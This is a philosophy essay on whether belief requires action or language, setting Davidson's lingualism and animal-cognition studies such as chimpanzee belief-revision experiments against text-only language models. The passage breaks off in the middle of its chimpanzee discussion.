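# Can Language Without Action Ground Belief? Animals, Inert Thinkers and Language Models

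## Theories of belief and the contrast between animals and language models

Belief is the state of taking something to be true, and philosophers of mind have long argued over which creatures, besides adult humans, can have it. Animals are the traditional hard case. When a dog hears a can opening and runs to the kitchen, its owner says that it thinks dinner is coming. The dog has no words, so the owner is judging by what it does. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text until they can continue any text plausibly, present the opposite case, in which there is language but no action. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the first widely recognized model of its kind. It could write fluently about dogs, dinners and kitchens, but it produced only text and could not go to a kitchen or look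 into one.

Adult humans both talk and act, so their case cannot show whether belief depends on language or on action. If a dog, which acts but does not talk, has beliefs, then belief does not require language. Belief does not require action if GPT-3 had beliefs, unless producing text is already a kind of action. The American philosopher Donald Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs because he held that belief requires language. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief* that most current theories attribute beliefs to animals more readily than Davidson did. Some of these theories may also turn out to attribute beliefs to language models more readily than anyone expected when the standard artificial examples were thermostats and chess computers.

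### How a text-only model produces text

A text-only language model takes in text and produces text, with no images, tools or body. It first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic. At each layer, a token's list is updated with information from the tokens before it, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "savings." The model then gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "She put the kettle on the," the token "stove" gets a high probability and "parliament" a tiny one. A sampling step picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The arithmetic depends on numbers that are set during training. Developers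 give the model the beginning of an existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust these numbers to make that token more likely. To make a chatbot, they train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies.

A language model's function from tokens to probabilities does nothing on its own. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2024) points out that it starts to behave only when somebody puts it inside two loops. The inner loop samples token after token to make a reply, and the outer loop alternates those replies with a user's messages. He thinks it misleading to talk about the beliefs of the bare function, because for him the idea of belief is "bound up with behaviour." He means this as a point about how people use the word, not as a discovery about what models are. The running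 chatbot is a more serious candidate for having beliefs, since it does behave.

### Content and attitude

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general pattern as "S A that P," where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. For example, a farmer hopes that it will rain on Saturday, a couple planning an outdoor wedding fears that it will, and a forecaster believes that it will. The three attitudes have the same content, but only the forecaster has made a mistake if Saturday stays dry. Having these attitudes does not require conscious reflection. Most of a person's beliefs, such as that there is a mug on the desk, are not in mind at any given moment, though they are normally available to guide inference and action.

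A theory of belief therefore has to explain both how a state comes to be about rain and what makes it a belief rather than a hope, a guess or an idle thought. A language model might have states with the right content but lack the attitude of belief. Researchers have found patterns inside such networks that track what a text is about, but a network can have a pattern that stands for rain without taking it to be true that it is raining.

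### What action does in each theory

Goldstein and Levinstein observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory of belief combines inner representations with dispositions to act. The theories disagree about what each contributes.

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that fit it. A disposition can exist without being displayed, as salt in a dry jar is still soluble. The best-known form of the view is from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), which Stanley quotes at length in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. A creature desires that P when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true if its beliefs were true. It believes that P when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true.

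Suppose a dog wants a biscuit and goes to the left-hand cupboard. Going there would get it a biscuit if the biscuits were on the left, so the dog believes that they are on the left. The definition also allows for false belief. If someone has moved the biscuits, the dog still goes to the left-hand cupboard and gets nothing, but its action would have worked had they been where the dog took them to be. The inference from action to belief depends on the dog wanting a biscuit, because a dog that wanted only to lie on the cool tiles by that cupboard would go to the same place and believe nothing about biscuits.

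This dependence on desire is an old objection to reducing belief to behavior. A person who thinks it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas keep rain off. Stalnaker accepted this circularity and defined belief and desire together. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two usually allows a decent guess at the third. An animal's drives are mostly feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, so in practice an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer is unsure of the desires as well as the beliefs.

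Stalnaker also distinguished what gives a belief its content from what makes it a belief, and he gave action the second role. Content comes from causal links running from the world to the believer. The rings of a tree indicate its age because, under the right conditions, their number depends on the tree's age in years. Likewise, a belief that P is a state that, under optimal conditions, a creature is in only if P. Many things, including trees, indicate without believing, and Stalnaker wrote that beliefs are beliefs "because of their connection, through desire, with action." On this account, a system that took in a great deal about the world but was not disposed to do anything with it could have states about rain, but none of them would be beliefs. This is about as strong a reason to doubt that a text-only model has beliefs as the literature on belief offers, but it is weaker than it looks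 because dispositionalists of this type usually count speech as action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, read "act" this way for both Stalnaker's view and interpretationism.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that best make sense of its behavior as rational. Daniel Dennett, one of its two main defenders, starts from prediction. Neighbors who see a woman boarding up her windows, making phone calls and stocking up on food can make sense of all this by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having the belief just is showing such a pattern of behavior, and he accepts that a good enough chess program would have beliefs too. Davidson, the other defender, imagined an interpreter who has to work out what a speaker of an unknown language means and believes, both at once, from what the speaker says and does. Interpretationists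 therefore need actions to interpret, but the amount and variety of those actions matter more than their kind, so chess moves can be enough.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tried to measure belief as this view understands it. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (a party game in which players try to unmask a hidden enemy), and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. From one group of answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, which they treated as the model's degree of belief and used to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly between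 80 and 95 percent of the time. They did much worse for weaker models, as one would expect if those models' answers were not consistent with one another.

For an interpretationist, this is evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about such cases. It is more limited as evidence about action. In some of the questions the instructions supplied the payoffs, so the experimenters had specified the desire themselves. The decisions were also only written answers, so no patient took a test because of them and the model got no feedback on outcomes.

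Representationalism puts the weight elsewhere. To believe something, on this view, is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role. Someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for a week, and brings it up when a video about snails comes on. The representationalist's explanation is a stored item that the video called up. Philosophers like to say that the item sits in the "belief box," which is shorthand for the role and not a place in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the causal links that people most often build into that role:

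- thinking about premises one believes tends to produce belief in what follows from them;
- attending to something in good conditions tends to produce beliefs about it;
- believing that an act would bring about something one wants tends to produce an intention to do it;
- believing something tends, when there is no reason to hide it, to lead to saying it.

Only the last two items on this list involve action, and the third requires only an intention, not movement. A text-only chatbot has no perception, but it has something that at least resembles the links to inference and assertion. People disagree about whether it has the link to intention. Representationalists also disagree about how many of these links a state can lack and still be a belief, and some of them require a good deal of behavior. Fred Dretske required a whole network of representations, partly acquired by learning and ready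 to guide what the organism does. His example was marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them down toward the oxygen-poor water where they thrive. The bacteria represent a direction and act on it, but on his account that is not enough for belief, because they have neither the network nor the learning.

Belief is also difficult to identify in practice from internal states alone. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) compare belief with acceptance, which is treating something as good enough to act on without necessarily taking it to be true. A defense lawyer, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Acceptance and belief can have the same content, and both guide behavior, but acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief stays steady until the evidence changes. Friedman and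 Duede conclude that researchers cannot distinguish the two by examining a model's internal state unless they also observe what the model does across many contexts. If they are right, even someone who thinks belief is an inner representation needs behavior to identify it.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) kept dispositionalism but widened the list of dispositions. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will say so if asked and will go to the fridge when thirsty. She is also apt to feel surprise on finding the fridge empty, to say "there's beer in my fridge" silently to herself, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. The dispositions to feel surprise and to speak silently are phenomenal, meaning that they are dispositions to have conscious experiences, and the disposition to draw conclusions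 is cognitive. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. A person believes to the extent that she matches the whole set of dispositions, which Schwitzgebel calls a stereotype. Someone who matches half of it is an in-between case, and neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite accurate.

On Schwitzgebel's view, outward action is one part of belief among several. A person who never moved could still match much of the dispositional profile, and a chatbot that talks and infers but feels nothing would match a different part. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on this view, an artificial system without consciousness could be a borderline believer at best. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that adding feelings and inferences does not rescue dispositionalism, and that its supposed advantage in handling in-between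 cases is no reason to prefer it to representationalism.

### Constitutive and evidential claims

Someone who insists that a language model cannot believe because it cannot act may mean that belief requires action (the constitutive claim) or that nobody can tell whether something has beliefs unless it acts (the evidential claim). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the underlying question as whether having dispositions to act as if P is "tantamount to believing P" or only an outward sign of believing it.

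A variation on one of Schwitzgebel's examples separates the constitutive claim from the evidential one. Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but speaking would set off a bomb, so he stays silent when a guest asks for one. If the trigger is then made so sensitive that any movement would set it off, Joe does nothing at all. He was sure of the beer a minute ago and has learned nothing new about the fridge, so it would be very strange to say that his belief disappeared when somebody armed the bomb. If he still has it, belief does not require action, and the constitutive claim in its plain form is false. The example does not weaken the evidential claim, because a stranger looking in through the window could not tell whether Joe thinks the fridge is full, thinks it is empty, or has never thought about it.

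Dispositionalists can answer that Joe is still disposed to go to the fridge, since he would go if someone took the bomb away. Schwitzgebel calls a circumstance like the bomb an excusing condition, because it blocks a disposition without removing it. So the case doesn't refute the more careful constitutive claim that there is no belief without a disposition to act. Refuting that claim would take a believer with no such disposition at all. Such a believer is harder to describe, partly because, as Schwitzgebel suspects, there may be no explicit rule that separates a blocked disposition from a missing one.

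The distinction matters for GPT-3. Joe has a working body but the bomb stops him from acting, whereas GPT-3 had no body, so its failure to act looks more like the lack of a disposition than a disposition that was blocked. Yet developers can connect a model of the same general type to a search engine or a robot arm, and it will produce commands for them. One could take this as proof that the model had the disposition all along, or say that the developers created it when they connected the model (and, often, trained it to use the connection). The theories above do not settle which description is right.

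Interpretationists have a reason to resist separating the evidential claim from the constitutive one at all. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn about them. If so, some possible behavior would reveal any given belief, and for an ideal observer the evidential claim becomes the constitutive one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a weaker version of interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs exactly when it is suitably interpretable as having them. They do not add the claim that believing consists in being interpretable.

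### What "action" can mean

In its narrowest sense, "action" means bodily movement. Language models without robots don't move, so if belief required movement, they would have no beliefs. But this definition fits poorly even for people, since a hiccup is a movement that nobody makes for a reason. In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) uses the standard term "intentional action" for what someone does for a reason. If a person wrote a chatbot's replies, readers would assume that she wanted to be helpful and believed what she wrote, and Frankish asks whether they should assume the same of the chatbot. An output counts as an intentional action only if a belief and a desire lie behind it, so we can't first establish that a chatbot acts intentionally and then infer that it has beliefs. We have to establish both together, as in Stalnaker's definitions.

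A wider use of "action" covers any output that serves a goal and whose results come back to the system. Shanahan cites the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. He adds that the environment may be nothing more than a text exchange with a user. Even a thermostat meets this definition. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, the philosopher Patrick Butlin sets a stricter standard, on which an agent must be able to learn which outputs help it reach a goal over several steps. A plain chatbot is a borderline case. It does receive the user's next message, but if that message is "thanks, that fixed it", the model has only the user's word that its advice worked. A model that runs a piece of code and receives the error message gets the result directly.

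Finally, action could include mental acts such as judging, deciding or working something out. A woman lying still in bed who concludes that today must be Thursday has done something, though no one could see it. Judging differs from believing in that it happens at a particular time, while a belief can last for years. On a strict dispositional view, the judgment is only one way the belief shows itself. If such acts count, the claim that belief needs action becomes much easier to accept but much less interesting, because it no longer requires the thinker to have any effect on the outside world.

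Most models that companies deploy in 2026 use tools. They search the web, run code and operate other software, and the results return to them as input, so they act in the wider sense whether or not they have beliefs. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each addition to a model, from images to tools to a robot body. The text-only model is now mainly useful for testing theories, because Stalnaker, Dennett and the representationalists give different reasons for saying that it has beliefs or that it lacks them.

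## The dog at the wrong tree: the argument that belief requires language

In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1973), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbor's cat. The cat runs toward an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm agreed with them. The dog wants the cat and is wrong about where it is, which explains why it is barking at an empty tree. But Malcolm thought it odd to say that the dog "has the thought" that the cat is up the tree.

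Davidson retold the story in "Rational Animals" (1982) and concluded that the dog believes nothing. He had already linked thought to speech in "Thought and Talk" (1975), where he wrote that only a creature able to interpret what someone else says can have thoughts. The view that only creatures with a language can have beliefs is called lingualism, and it is much older than Davidson. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Descartes gave two arguments against thought in animals, one from language and one from action. In the first, he treated speech as the sign of thought and observed that no animal had ever given that sign. Davidson went further and held that a creature without language has no thoughts for any sign to reveal, which makes his claim constitutive and not just evidential.

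### Davidson's premises

Davidson's argument has four premises. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) quotes three of them from "Rational Animals," and the one about descriptions appears earlier in the same essay.

1. Beliefs come only in networks, so a creature that believes anything must believe a great many other things.
2. Whether a report of a belief is true depends on how the report describes the thing the belief is about.
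3. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
4. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.

The two premises about the concept of belief, if true, are enough to show that a creature without language has no beliefs. Since wanting, fearing and intending all depend on belief, such a creature would have none of those attitudes either. The premises about networks and descriptions are meant only to weaken the confidence of the people at the window.

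### The oldest tree in sight

Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? The question has an answer for a person, who may believe that the cat is in the oak and have no opinion about the age of the trees. Replacing "the oak" with "the oldest tree in sight" would then turn a true report of her belief into a false one. It is hard to see what would make either answer right for the dog. Couto (2022) gives a similar example, in which a dog called Fido wags his tail because his owner, who is the President of the United States, is home. Fido's wagging doesn't help us decide whether he believes that the President is home.

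One way out is to leave the description open and say only that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the dog must still pick the tree out somehow. If it picks it out as a tree, it needs a network of general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. In the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson gives the example of someone wondering whether she is looking at a black snake. She needs beliefs such as that a snake is an animal, that it has no feet, that it is smaller than a mountain and that a black thing is not green. No particular one of these beliefs is required, but if she had none of them, there would be no reason to say that her thought was about snakes.

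As a point about content this is plausible. We could easily build a machine that hangs out washing whenever its light sensor passes a certain level, and few people would say it believes the sun is shining. But the dog is much better informed than this machine. It behaves as if trees stay where they are and cats can climb them but dogs can't. Davidson himself accepted that there is "a continuum of cases" and saw little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. On a continuum, the dog's smaller network is a reason to credit it with fewer and cruder beliefs than ours, rather than none.

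Susan Hurley develops such a view in *Making sense of animals*. She argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality," where their reasons for acting are tied to one context. For example, a monkey might work out from two fights which of three rivals is the strongest, but be unable to use the same reasoning to find the largest of three fruits. The monkey has no general ability to draw conclusions, but Hurley claims that within its island it can still meet the demands Davidson cared about, because its reasons are coherent and it can make mistakes.

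Ludwig thinks the example of the oldest tree shows only that human words are too fine-grained for dogs. He borrows a comparison from Davidson himself. Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same afternoon because numbers have more structure than temperatures do, but the afternoon still has a temperature. In the same way, "the cat is up the oak" and "the cat is up that big thing" may be equally good reports of one state of the dog.

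In *Davidson on Believers*, the philosopher Adina Roskies adds an objection to the logic of Davidson's argument. Davidson suggested that beliefs have a definite content and that only language can supply it. Roskies points out that beliefs could share this feature with sentences without needing sentences, because something else might have it too. Or the content might come from an inner language. Jerry Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an internal code that nobody speaks, and a dog could have such a code without being able to say a word. Roskies also doubts that all human beliefs have a definite content.

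These replies do not prove that the dog has beliefs, but they leave the people at the window with a reasonable case. To refute that case, Davidson will have to rely on his argument from the concept of belief.

### Surprise and objective truth

It is not obvious why believing something should require the concept of belief, since having a liver doesn't require the concept of a liver. Davidson's explanation begins with mistakes. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, reaches in, finds nothing and is surprised. A man with no opinion about what was in his pocket would not be surprised to find it empty. For Davidson, the first man's surprise consists in realizing that his belief was false. That realization is a belief about a belief, and it requires the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks. Davidson called this idea the concept of objective truth, and he thought that having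 it was the same as having the concept of belief.

According to the argument, any belief can be false, and to have a belief, one must understand that it can be false. Someone who understands this has the concept of objective truth, and so the concept of belief.

The step from "can be false" to "must understand that it can be false" needs defending, since a belief could be false without the believer ever having considered the possibility. Davidson defends it by asking whose mistake it is. When an earthworm eats poison, an observer can say that something has gone wrong, but the worm hasn't mistaken the poison for food, because it only responded to a stimulus by eating. If responding differently to different things were enough for having concepts, Davidson wrote, worms would have the concepts of dry and moist, and sunflowers those of day and night. He also imagined a robot designed to survive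 in hostile country, with sensors, limbs, defenses and the ability to learn. He thought that it would make mistakes only from its designer's point of view and would not be thinking.

The robot case matters to the question of action because the robot can do a great deal. On Stalnaker's definitions, a machine would be well on its way to having beliefs if it reliably acted in ways that would get it energy if certain things were true. Davidson thinks the robot lacks something that no amount of action would supply.

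Davidson was right that there must be some difference between a believer and a sunflower, but it is less clear that the difference is having the concept of belief. Suppose the dog gives up on the oak, sniffs around and goes to the maple. It has corrected itself, which no sunflower does, and as far as anyone can tell it did so without considering its own earlier state of mind. Davidson answered cases like this in a passage that Couto quotes, where he compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The behavior improves, but nobody has learned that the old behavior was incorrect. The comparison is a little unfair, because the dog looks for the cat somewhere else and a bathtub does nothing like that. The dispute is about whether anything lies between a bathtub and a person who can think "I was wrong."

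Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025), a blogger's summary of the essay, objects that if belief requires a belief about belief, that further belief will require another, and so on forever. Davidson can avoid this regress because he requires only that a believer have some beliefs about beliefs, not one for each belief it holds. But his view still has a difficult consequence. A child can't first have simple beliefs about balls and beds and later discover that they are beliefs, so it must acquire the simple beliefs and the concept of belief together.

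### Triangulation

Even if belief requires the concept of belief, it doesn't follow that the concept requires language. In "Rational Animals," Davidson admitted that he had no proof that it does and offered an analogy from surveying. A surveyor can find out how far away an object is without going to it, by measuring its direction from each end of a line of known length. If the line is 100 meters long and the object lies at 45 degrees to it from both ends, the object is 50 meters from the line. Someone who could never leave one spot would know only the object's direction. Davidson thought that such a person couldn't even make sense of the question of how far away it was.

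He proposed that the difference between how things are and how they seem also requires two points of view. Two creatures respond to the same object and to each other, and language connects them. If one says that the animal on the hill is a goat and the other says it is a sheep, at least one must be wrong, and which one depends on the animal, not on either speaker. Ludwig explains why this distinction should be so useful when we talk to people. Anyone interpreting a speaker has to assume that she is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly rational. Sometimes these assumptions conflict, and the interpreter can see her as rational only by concluding that she has made a mistake.

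Davidson gave an example in "What Thought Requires" (2001), one of the essays in the 2004 collection. Two individuals see a lion, and each hides behind a tree and sees the other hide. After this has happened several times, each will hide when he sees the other hide, even if he hasn't seen a lion himself. One day the light is poor, and one of them responds to a lion as he usually responds to a gazelle. His companion's response now provides a standard by which his own was incorrect. Davidson described these conditions as necessary for having the idea of error, "though certainly not sufficient."

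Davidson also used triangulation to explain what a thought is about. When a child learns to say "cow" in front of a cow, the causes of her response include the cow, the light coming from it, the pattern on her retina and whatever brought cows into existence long ago. We naturally say she is thinking about the cow, but something has to determine which of these causes her thought is about. Davidson proposed that a second person does this. The cow is the nearest cause the two people share, since each has their own retinas and receives different rays of light.

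Ludwig doubts that a second person helps enough to fix what a thought is about. He imagines two people watching the television news who cry out at the same moment. Their cries have several causes in common, including the screen, the broadcast signal, the studio and the events in the report. If we chose the nearest shared cause, we would pick the screen, which is probably not what upset them. In practice people settle such questions easily because they find the same things interesting. But this relies on their shared psychology, and Davidson wanted to fix the contents of thoughts from facts that anyone could observe without assuming anything about minds.

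Davidson uses triangulation to argue that the concept of error requires language, but this argument faces a more direct objection. Ludwig describes someone who sees a man standing on a hillside, walks toward him and two minutes later sees only a small withered tree. She believes that men do not turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. If she has the concept of a false belief, she has an obvious use for it in judging what she thought two minutes ago. She has had two points of view on the same thing without anyone else present.

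The surveying analogy supports Ludwig here. A surveyor can walk to the far end of the line herself, so she doesn't need a colleague there, and Davidson described himself as free to triangulate because he could move. In the hillside case, the second point of view also comes from walking and looking again. If this is enough to give the idea of error a use, action and perception can do what Davidson thought only conversation could.

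Ludwig's other counterexample is Malcolm's dog, though he remembers the cat as a squirrel. The people at the window discover a point of view different from their own by watching the dog, without sharing a language with it. Davidson cannot reply that the dog has no point of view, because that is what he is trying to prove. Roskies likewise sees no reason why triangulation requires speech rather than some other joint activity. She also doubts that triangulation could produce the idea of an objective world, since nobody can treat another creature as a second observer without already taking that creature to be part of such a world.

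Davidson would probably have said that a solitary creature's second look is just another response, and that nothing makes it a correction of the first. He took this idea from Wittgenstein and applied it to an octopus that has learned to choose the letter W. If the octopus picks a V, its trainers call that an error, but its choices fit some other rule, so there is no reason to think it was trying to follow theirs. Ludwig's walker differs from the octopus because she already believes that men do not turn into trees, and this belief makes her second look a correction. Davidson could ask how she came to have such a belief without language, but whether a creature can have beliefs without language is the question his argument was supposed to settle.

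Ludwig notes that having a concept means being able to apply it, not having already applied it. So on the weakest version of Davidson's requirement that Ludwig considers, a believer would need to be able to communicate but would not need to have ever communicated with anyone. Even on this version, language would still be necessary for belief if the rest of the argument worked.

### Three senses of "concept of belief"

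Roskies mainly objects that Davidson never settled what he meant by "the concept of belief." She distinguishes three senses and tests his argument with each.

In the most demanding sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it understands that someone else can have a false picture of the world. Most children do not show this understanding on the standard psychological tests until they are about four. Yet a child of two or three will say "I think the ball is under the bed," and it would be very strange to deny that she has beliefs. So if the standard tests are right, belief does not require the concept in this sense. Some psychologists trust newer tests, on which infants seem to understand false belief before they can talk. If they are right, the demanding concept does not require language, and one of Davidson's premises still fails.

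In the least demanding sense, having the concept of belief means only grasping the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. This sense fits Davidson's remarks about surprise. Roskies cites experiments in which infants and monkeys look longer at events that violate their expectations. She takes this as surprise, and therefore as evidence that creatures without language have the concept in this sense.

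Longer looking shows only that something in the infant has registered a mismatch between what it expected and what it saw. When developers train a language model, their software computes a mismatch for every token, and nobody regards the result as a belief about a belief. Davidson used "surprise" to mean recognizing the mismatch as one's own mistake. In "The Problem of Objectivity" (1995), he wrote that nobody can be surprised, or even have an expectation, without having the concept of objective truth. This protects his argument from the looking experiments, but it also makes surprise useless as a test, because observers would have to know whether a baby had beliefs before they could know whether it was surprised.

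In the third sense, which lies between the other two, a creature has the concept of belief if it can attribute mental states to itself or others, even if it does not fully understand false belief. Roskies thinks the evidence is less clear here, although some apes and monkeys seem to keep track of what their rivals can see. She argues that Davidson gave no reason why a believer should need this ability. It seems that a creature would have to believe things before it could have beliefs about its beliefs.

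She thinks the argument persuades people because the phrase "the concept of belief" shifts in meaning. The premise that belief requires the concept of belief sounds right if the concept is a minimal sense that things may not be as they seem. The premise that the concept requires language sounds right if it is the full adult understanding of other minds. If the phrase changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. Davidson could answer by keeping to one sense, most likely the concept of objective truth as he understood it. He would then need to argue that a dog must have that concept to be wrong about a cat, and that only speakers can have it.

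### Attempts to repair or soften the argument

Roger Fellows tried to strengthen the argument in 2000 with new defenses of both premises about the concept of belief. He also warned against the common mistake of concluding that a cat literally believes there is a mouse in the house because treating it as having that belief helps to predict what it will do. David Beisecker replied in 2002 that the new defenses were unpersuasive, and he questioned the strategy, shared by Fellows and Davidson, of giving the concept of belief such a special place. An alternative is that believers need only a simple awareness of error, such as young vervet monkeys may have when adults seem to correct their alarm calls.

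Fellows is right that prediction alone does not prove belief, but it may still be evidence of belief, so the warning helps Davidson less than it seems to. Roskies compares this to a doctor treating a rash as evidence of Lyme disease, although many people with rashes do not have the disease and some people with the disease have no rash. She also points out that Davidson would have been willing to credit a silent person with beliefs because of how the person behaved. If behavior is evidence of belief in a silent person, Davidson needs a separate reason for ignoring it in a dog.

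Hans-Johann Glock drew a more moderate conclusion from Davidson's arguments. He placed his view between lingualism and the view that animals' thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He held that animals can have simple thoughts, of the kind their behavior can express. The dog can think that the cat is up the tree, but it can't think that the cat will be back a week on Tuesday, because nothing it could do without words would express that thought. Glock drew on the premises about networks and descriptions, which give reasons to think that language greatly extends what a creature can believe. He rejected only the further inference that creatures without language have no beliefs at all.

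Couto defends Davidson differently, arguing that most of his critics have misread him. On her reading, he never denied that animals think but showed only that nobody could ever confirm it, because countless systems of belief would fit Fido's behavior equally well and Fido can't say which one is his. This would make Davidson a skeptic about animal minds, whose claim was about the evidence for belief rather than, as his critics thought, about what belief requires. She quotes his remark in "Thought and Talk" that what he had outlined was "not an argument, but a proposal, and a proposal we need not accept."

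But that remark comes three pages before the end of the essay, and the argument from the concept of belief comes after it. Other passages are also hard to reconcile with her reading. According to Notes from the Wired, Davidson said explicitly in "Rational Animals" that he was not just claiming that we can't know whether speechless creatures think. According to a footnote in the essay, he had already lectured on the subject at least ten times under the title "Why Animals Can't Think." In 2001 he was still writing that speechless creatures "lack the conceptual framework which supports propositional attitudes."

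Skepticism would also have been awkward for Davidson. As an interpretationist, he would have had to say that a dog has no beliefs if even a fully informed interpreter could never find any. Couto's version of the claim is easier to defend than lingualism, but it is probably not Davidson's.

### What follows for something that has language

Even if all these objections fail and Davidson was right about the dog, it would follow only that belief requires language. If producing fluent text counts as having a language, a text-only language model meets that requirement and the dog does not, but the argument gives no reason to think that meeting it is enough for belief.

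Davidson also wrote, conversely, that linguistic communication "suffices" to show that a creature has the concept of belief. Ludwig takes him to have held that the ability to speak and interpret others is both necessary and sufficient for propositional attitudes. But by communication Davidson meant much more than producing sentences. Each party must have the concept of a world that they share and must correctly take the other to have it too. On his account of triangulation, there must also be things in that world to which they both respond. This was part of his objection to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether machines think by questioning them in writing. Davidson did not doubt that someone could, in principle, build a machine that thinks, but he did not accept that a machine's answers alone could show that it thinks.

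## Chimpanzees and infants: belief credited from behavior alone

Davidson thought that an animal could stop doing the wrong thing without realizing that it had been wrong. In October 2025 the psychologists Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published a study in *Science*, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, that comes fairly close to testing this. At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, they hid pieces of apple in boxes and gave chimpanzees clues about where the apple was. After a chimpanzee chose a box, they sometimes showed it that the clue had been worthless.

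### The stone and the leaf

The researchers began with an easier task. A chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one of two boxes, chose a box, got a clue pointing to the other one, and chose again. In one version, seeing apple through a window in the box was the strong clue and hearing something rattle was the weak one. In another, the rattle was the strong clue and a few crumbs were the weak one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary of the work, reports that the fifteen chimpanzees changed their minds much more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did.

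Engelmann gave this result little weight. *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) reports that he thinks many other animals would pass the same test. An animal could pass by going to whichever box had given the more exciting cue.

Two further experiments made that explanation less likely. In one, the researchers showed a chimpanzee three boxes, with a strong clue for one, a weak clue for another and no clue for the third. They then took away the box with the strong clue. The animals mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they had not ignored that clue when they also had a stronger one. In the other experiment, the researchers either rattled the same box twice or let the chimpanzee hear a second piece of food drop into it. According to ScienceAlert, the second piece of food influenced the animals more than the second rattle, which gave them no new information.

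The last experiment in the series, with twenty-two chimpanzees, matters most here. An animal heard a rattle from a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out of it either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In a visual version, the animal saw what looked like apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or one with a picture of an apple glued to it. In each case the animal could stay with its box or switch.

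The chimpanzees switched more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27, with one degree of freedom). If the two conditions made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. The effect was about the same for sounds as for sights. Engelmann told Krywko that the animals followed the evidence in about 80 percent of cases, and that about 18 out of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

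The leaf control makes the experiment convincing. In both cases, a human interferes with the box the chimpanzee chose by removing something inedible, either a stone or a leaf. If that alone put the chimpanzees off, the leaf should have put them off as much as the stone did. They seem to have responded to the fact that a stone can rattle.

### Revising a belief and thinking about it

Philosophers distinguish two ways new evidence can count against a belief. Suppose a man remembers that there are tomatoes in the pantry. If he opens the pantry and finds none, he has an overriding defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. If he instead realizes that he is remembering last month's shopping, he has an undermining defeater, which removes his reason for the belief without showing whether the belief is true. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, the source of this example, argues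 that people respond to an empty pantry without having to think about their evidence. Responding to undermining defeaters seems more demanding, because they are evidence about evidence.

The stone is an undermining defeater, since a box that holds a stone might hold apple too. Engelmann therefore thinks the chimpanzees were reflecting on their reasons. As he described their reasoning in 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, the animal believed there was food in the box because it heard it, but the stone defeats that evidence, so it has to give up the belief. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who did not work on the study, told Live Science, in *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, that this experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two do not. To respond as they did, the animals had to keep track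 of the original clue and connect the new one to it.

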